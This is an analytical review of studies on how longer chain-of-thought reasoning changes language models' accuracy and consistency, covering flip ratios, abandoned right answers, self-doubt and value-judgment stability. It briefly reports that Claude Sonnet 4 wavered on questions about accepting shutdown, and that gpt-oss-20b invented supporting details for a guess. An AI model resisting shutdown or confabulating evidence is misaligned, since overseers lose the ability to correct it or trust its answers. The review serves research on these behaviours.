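The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

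In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or, in the software task, with the number of actions. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on nearly every try when asked about being disconnected, though the researchers picked this example for its high variance. Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones.

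Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size. In a survey they also report, the animals, humans, organisations and AI models that were judged more intelligent were judged less coherent. Only 11 people gave rankings, five of intelligence and six of coherence, so the survey is weak evidence.

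### Longer attempts at the same question

Models tend to reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty alone could make error-incoherence rise with reasoning length. To test this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question at that question's median reasoning length, and did the same with the number of actions in the software task. Each question then contributed equally to the short and long groups, so the groups could not differ in question difficulty.

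The longer attempts were still substantially more incoherent, while accuracy was about the same. Total error was similar, but more of it came from variance, so two long attempts at a question disagreed more often than two short ones.

This is good evidence against the objection, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes instability. An attempt may be long because the model made a mistake in its reasoning. The example questions in the GPQA prompts also varied between attempts, and some sets of examples may have made reasoning both longer and less stable.

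The results for reasoning budgets suggest that long reasoning is more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it. A larger budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Naturally longer reasoning, however, was associated with higher error-incoherence, and this effect was much larger. An attempt that is unusually long for its question is therefore a better warning sign than a high budget, which doesn't determine how much a model reasons.

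Averaging several attempts reduced variance more dependably than reasoning for longer. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging several ordinary chains of thought may therefore give a more stable answer than using one very long one.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tracked how individual answers changed as reasoning grew longer. They set budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If a model began to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and at the limit they made it answer. A positive flip is a change from a wrong answer to a right one between consecutive budgets, and a negative flip is the reverse. The flip ratio divides negative flips by positive ones, so a ratio above 1 means further reasoning spoils more answers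 than it corrects.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Positive flips | Negative flips | Flip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 118 | 38 | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 87 | 52 | 0.60 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 67 | 58 | 0.87 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 43 | 61 | 1.42 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 24 | 79 | 3.29 |
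| 16,000 | 54.9% | 11 | 83 | 7.55 |

The ratio passed 1 at about 7,000 tokens. On a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, it passed 1 at 2,000 tokens for the two easiest levels and at 8,000 for the hardest.

However, the flip counts contradict the accuracy figures. According to the paper, each row counts all flips from that budget up to 16,000 tokens. A positive flip adds one right answer and a negative flip removes one. With 61 negative and 43 positive flips after 8,000 tokens, accuracy should have been lower at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000, but it was 1.1 points higher. The number of negative flips also increases down the table, although each row should include every flip in the rows below it. These errors make the thresholds based on the flip ratios doubtful. The budgets that gave the highest accuracy support the same general pattern, with about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level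 and 7,500 for the hardest.

Accuracy fell only slightly between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.9 points, about half a problem out of 60, and the other model, s1-32B, lost 1.8. The evidence of a decline is somewhat stronger on GPQA, where DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, about five questions out of 198.

The researchers also read 80 randomly chosen negative flips. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one, it had correctly counted 220 arrangements, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198. In another 16, it tried a second method and made an error, and in the last 10, its text degraded. These cases show how models lose correct answers, but not how often. Adding "Wait" may also have made the models more likely to question their answers.

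Counting changes in both directions is still a good idea, because a net gain can hide losses. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), raising one model's effort from low to medium gave a net gain of 16 solved questions. But at medium effort, the model failed all four attempts at each of five questions it had solved at low effort.

### Which chains are still running

Zhou, Ling and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in chains that grew long without being forced to, from 54.2% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000–16,000. But the longest chains tend to be on hard problems, so accuracy can fall with length even if no answer gets worse. For example, if three of four chains have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75% to 50%.

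In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) found that accuracy among unfinished chains from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy fell by 16.8 points because chains that finished left the group, but it rose by 8.5 points because the answers in the remaining chains improved. The pattern was similar in five other small models, except that accuracy among one model's unfinished chains rose.

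They also tested directly whether continuing to reason loses correct answers. They took 379 points in the reasoning where the small model already had the right answer and continued from each one four times. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even a rule that always stopped at the best checkpoint would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

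This criticism doesn't apply to the forced budgets in *When More Thinking Hurts*, where every problem stays in the sample, but it weakens the claim that the same decline occurs naturally.

### Answers reached and abandoned

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report far more abandoned answers. They interrupted each chain of thought before the first line and at every line break to see what the model would answer. Reasoning after the first correct answer is verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong.

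Most of the tests used images, but Qwen3 and InternS1 were also tested on text. Qwen3 reached a right answer but ended with a wrong one on 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of AIME problems. InternS1 did so on 20.3% and 33.3%. If Qwen3 had stopped at its first right answer every time, its GPQA accuracy would have been 77.9% instead of 55.8%.

That gain is not achievable in practice, because only someone with the answer key knows when to stop. Some of the "reached" answers were also probably lucky guesses. A model that guessed independently among four options at three points would be right at least once 58% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so luck can't explain much of that result.

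Interrupting a model often can also pick up changes of answer that would not have lasted. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three short-lived changes of answer per chain of thought on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Zhou, Rong and Lin produced such a change by inserting a false correction at 90 points where the model had been right. The model was then right 32.2% of the time if made to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time if allowed to continue, almost the same as without the false correction. The frequency of interruption probably explains part of the gap between the two studies' results, though they also used different models and problems.

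When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models after their answer had stayed the same for five steps, average reasoning length fell by about half, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Another model sorted 4,842 harmful cases by type of error. Most involved misread images or faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the most common type for any combination of model and test. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

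### Three ways reasoning could go wrong

One proposed mechanism is repeated self-doubt. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted signs of doubt in 960 chains of thought that a small NVIDIA model wrote for competition problems. Even among chains of similar length, wrong ones contained more recalculation and self-contradiction. The difference may partly reflect problem difficulty, because chains of equal length can come from different problems. Doubt can also be useful. After the researchers trained the model to avoid abandoning right answers, its correct chains contained about twice as many resolved contradictions as those of a conventionally trained copy.

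Another possibility is that each step brings in a new consideration at random. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance accumulates in this way unless something corrects it, though they did not test the mechanism. A simple model shows when this would matter. Suppose that a model begins with a leaning of strength $b$ towards one option. Each of $n$ steps adds a consideration that favours this option by $m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the considerations are independent and normally distributed, the model ends up choosing the option with probability

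$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b + mn}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. If the considerations are balanced ($m = 0$), the probability falls from 84% after 4 steps to 60% after 64. If they slightly favour the option ($m = 0.1$), it rises from 92% to 97%. Long reasoning would then stabilise choices where the reasons mostly point one way, as in arithmetic, and unsettle those where they are evenly balanced.

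A model may instead grow more confident in an early guess. Zhao and colleagues describe a chain of thought in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote that something happened "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" and gave the wrong answer. At low reasoning effort, it had declined to answer the same question. On one set of factual questions, 95% of the model's new wrong answers at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort.

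When the model answered wrongly, its final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% at high effort. The high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so the lower percentage means that most of the extra reasoning came after the guess, not that the model guessed sooner. That reasoning could only confirm or overturn the guess.

This kind of confidence can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. For example, a model might give the same wrong answer in 60% of tries and the right answer in the rest. If reasoning raises that 60% to 95%, the answers become more consistent, but accuracy falls from 40% to 5%. This happens only if the early guess is usually the same. If the guess varies between tries, each chain will produce a confident argument for a different answer.

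### Overthinking without an answer key

When a model chooses between two posters, no answer key shows whether a change of mind was a positive or a negative flip. Bias and error-incoherence are undefined for the same reason. Variance is still measurable, because it requires only repeated answers. If the model chooses option $c$ with probability $p_c$, the chance that two tries differ is

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2.$$

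A researcher could compare this figure between the longer and shorter attempts at each question, as Hägele and colleagues did for GPQA. None of the preference studies described here makes this comparison, but several measure instability in other ways.

Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from their safety questions and measured how much the meaning of each model's answers varied. The variation generally increased with reasoning length. This comparison was between different questions, though, so question difficulty could be the cause.

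Difficulty is a serious concern for value judgments too. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that six reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought about the content-moderation dilemmas that people took longer to decide. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning models' moral verdicts agreed across three prompt layouts 37.9% of the time when the models re-checked their conclusions under all three, compared with 76.2% when they never re-checked. But when one model re-checked its conclusion about a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which suggests that ambiguous dilemmas caused both the re-checking and the disagreement. QwQ-32B, which often went back and forth with "but wait", changed 22.9% of its verdicts, compared with 17.2% to 18.7% for the other three models.

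*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured stability by sampling ten long answers to each question and checking whether they implied the same ranking of values. The rankings were more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for questions about society, such as crime and politics.

An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that more reasoning can make judgments less consistent when there is no answer key. GPT-5 rated the same ideas repeatedly at four levels of reasoning effort. Its ratings agreed most often at minimal effort, over 60% of the time on average, less often at low effort, and considerably less often at medium and high. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because the ideas were the same at every level. However, the ratings at minimal effort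 were not necessarily better.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) varied Claude Opus 5's effort setting on forced choices and found no detectable change in its choices. The model reasoned on none of 720 prompts at medium effort, on 24 at high effort and on about a fifth at the highest setting. With so little reasoning at any setting, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.
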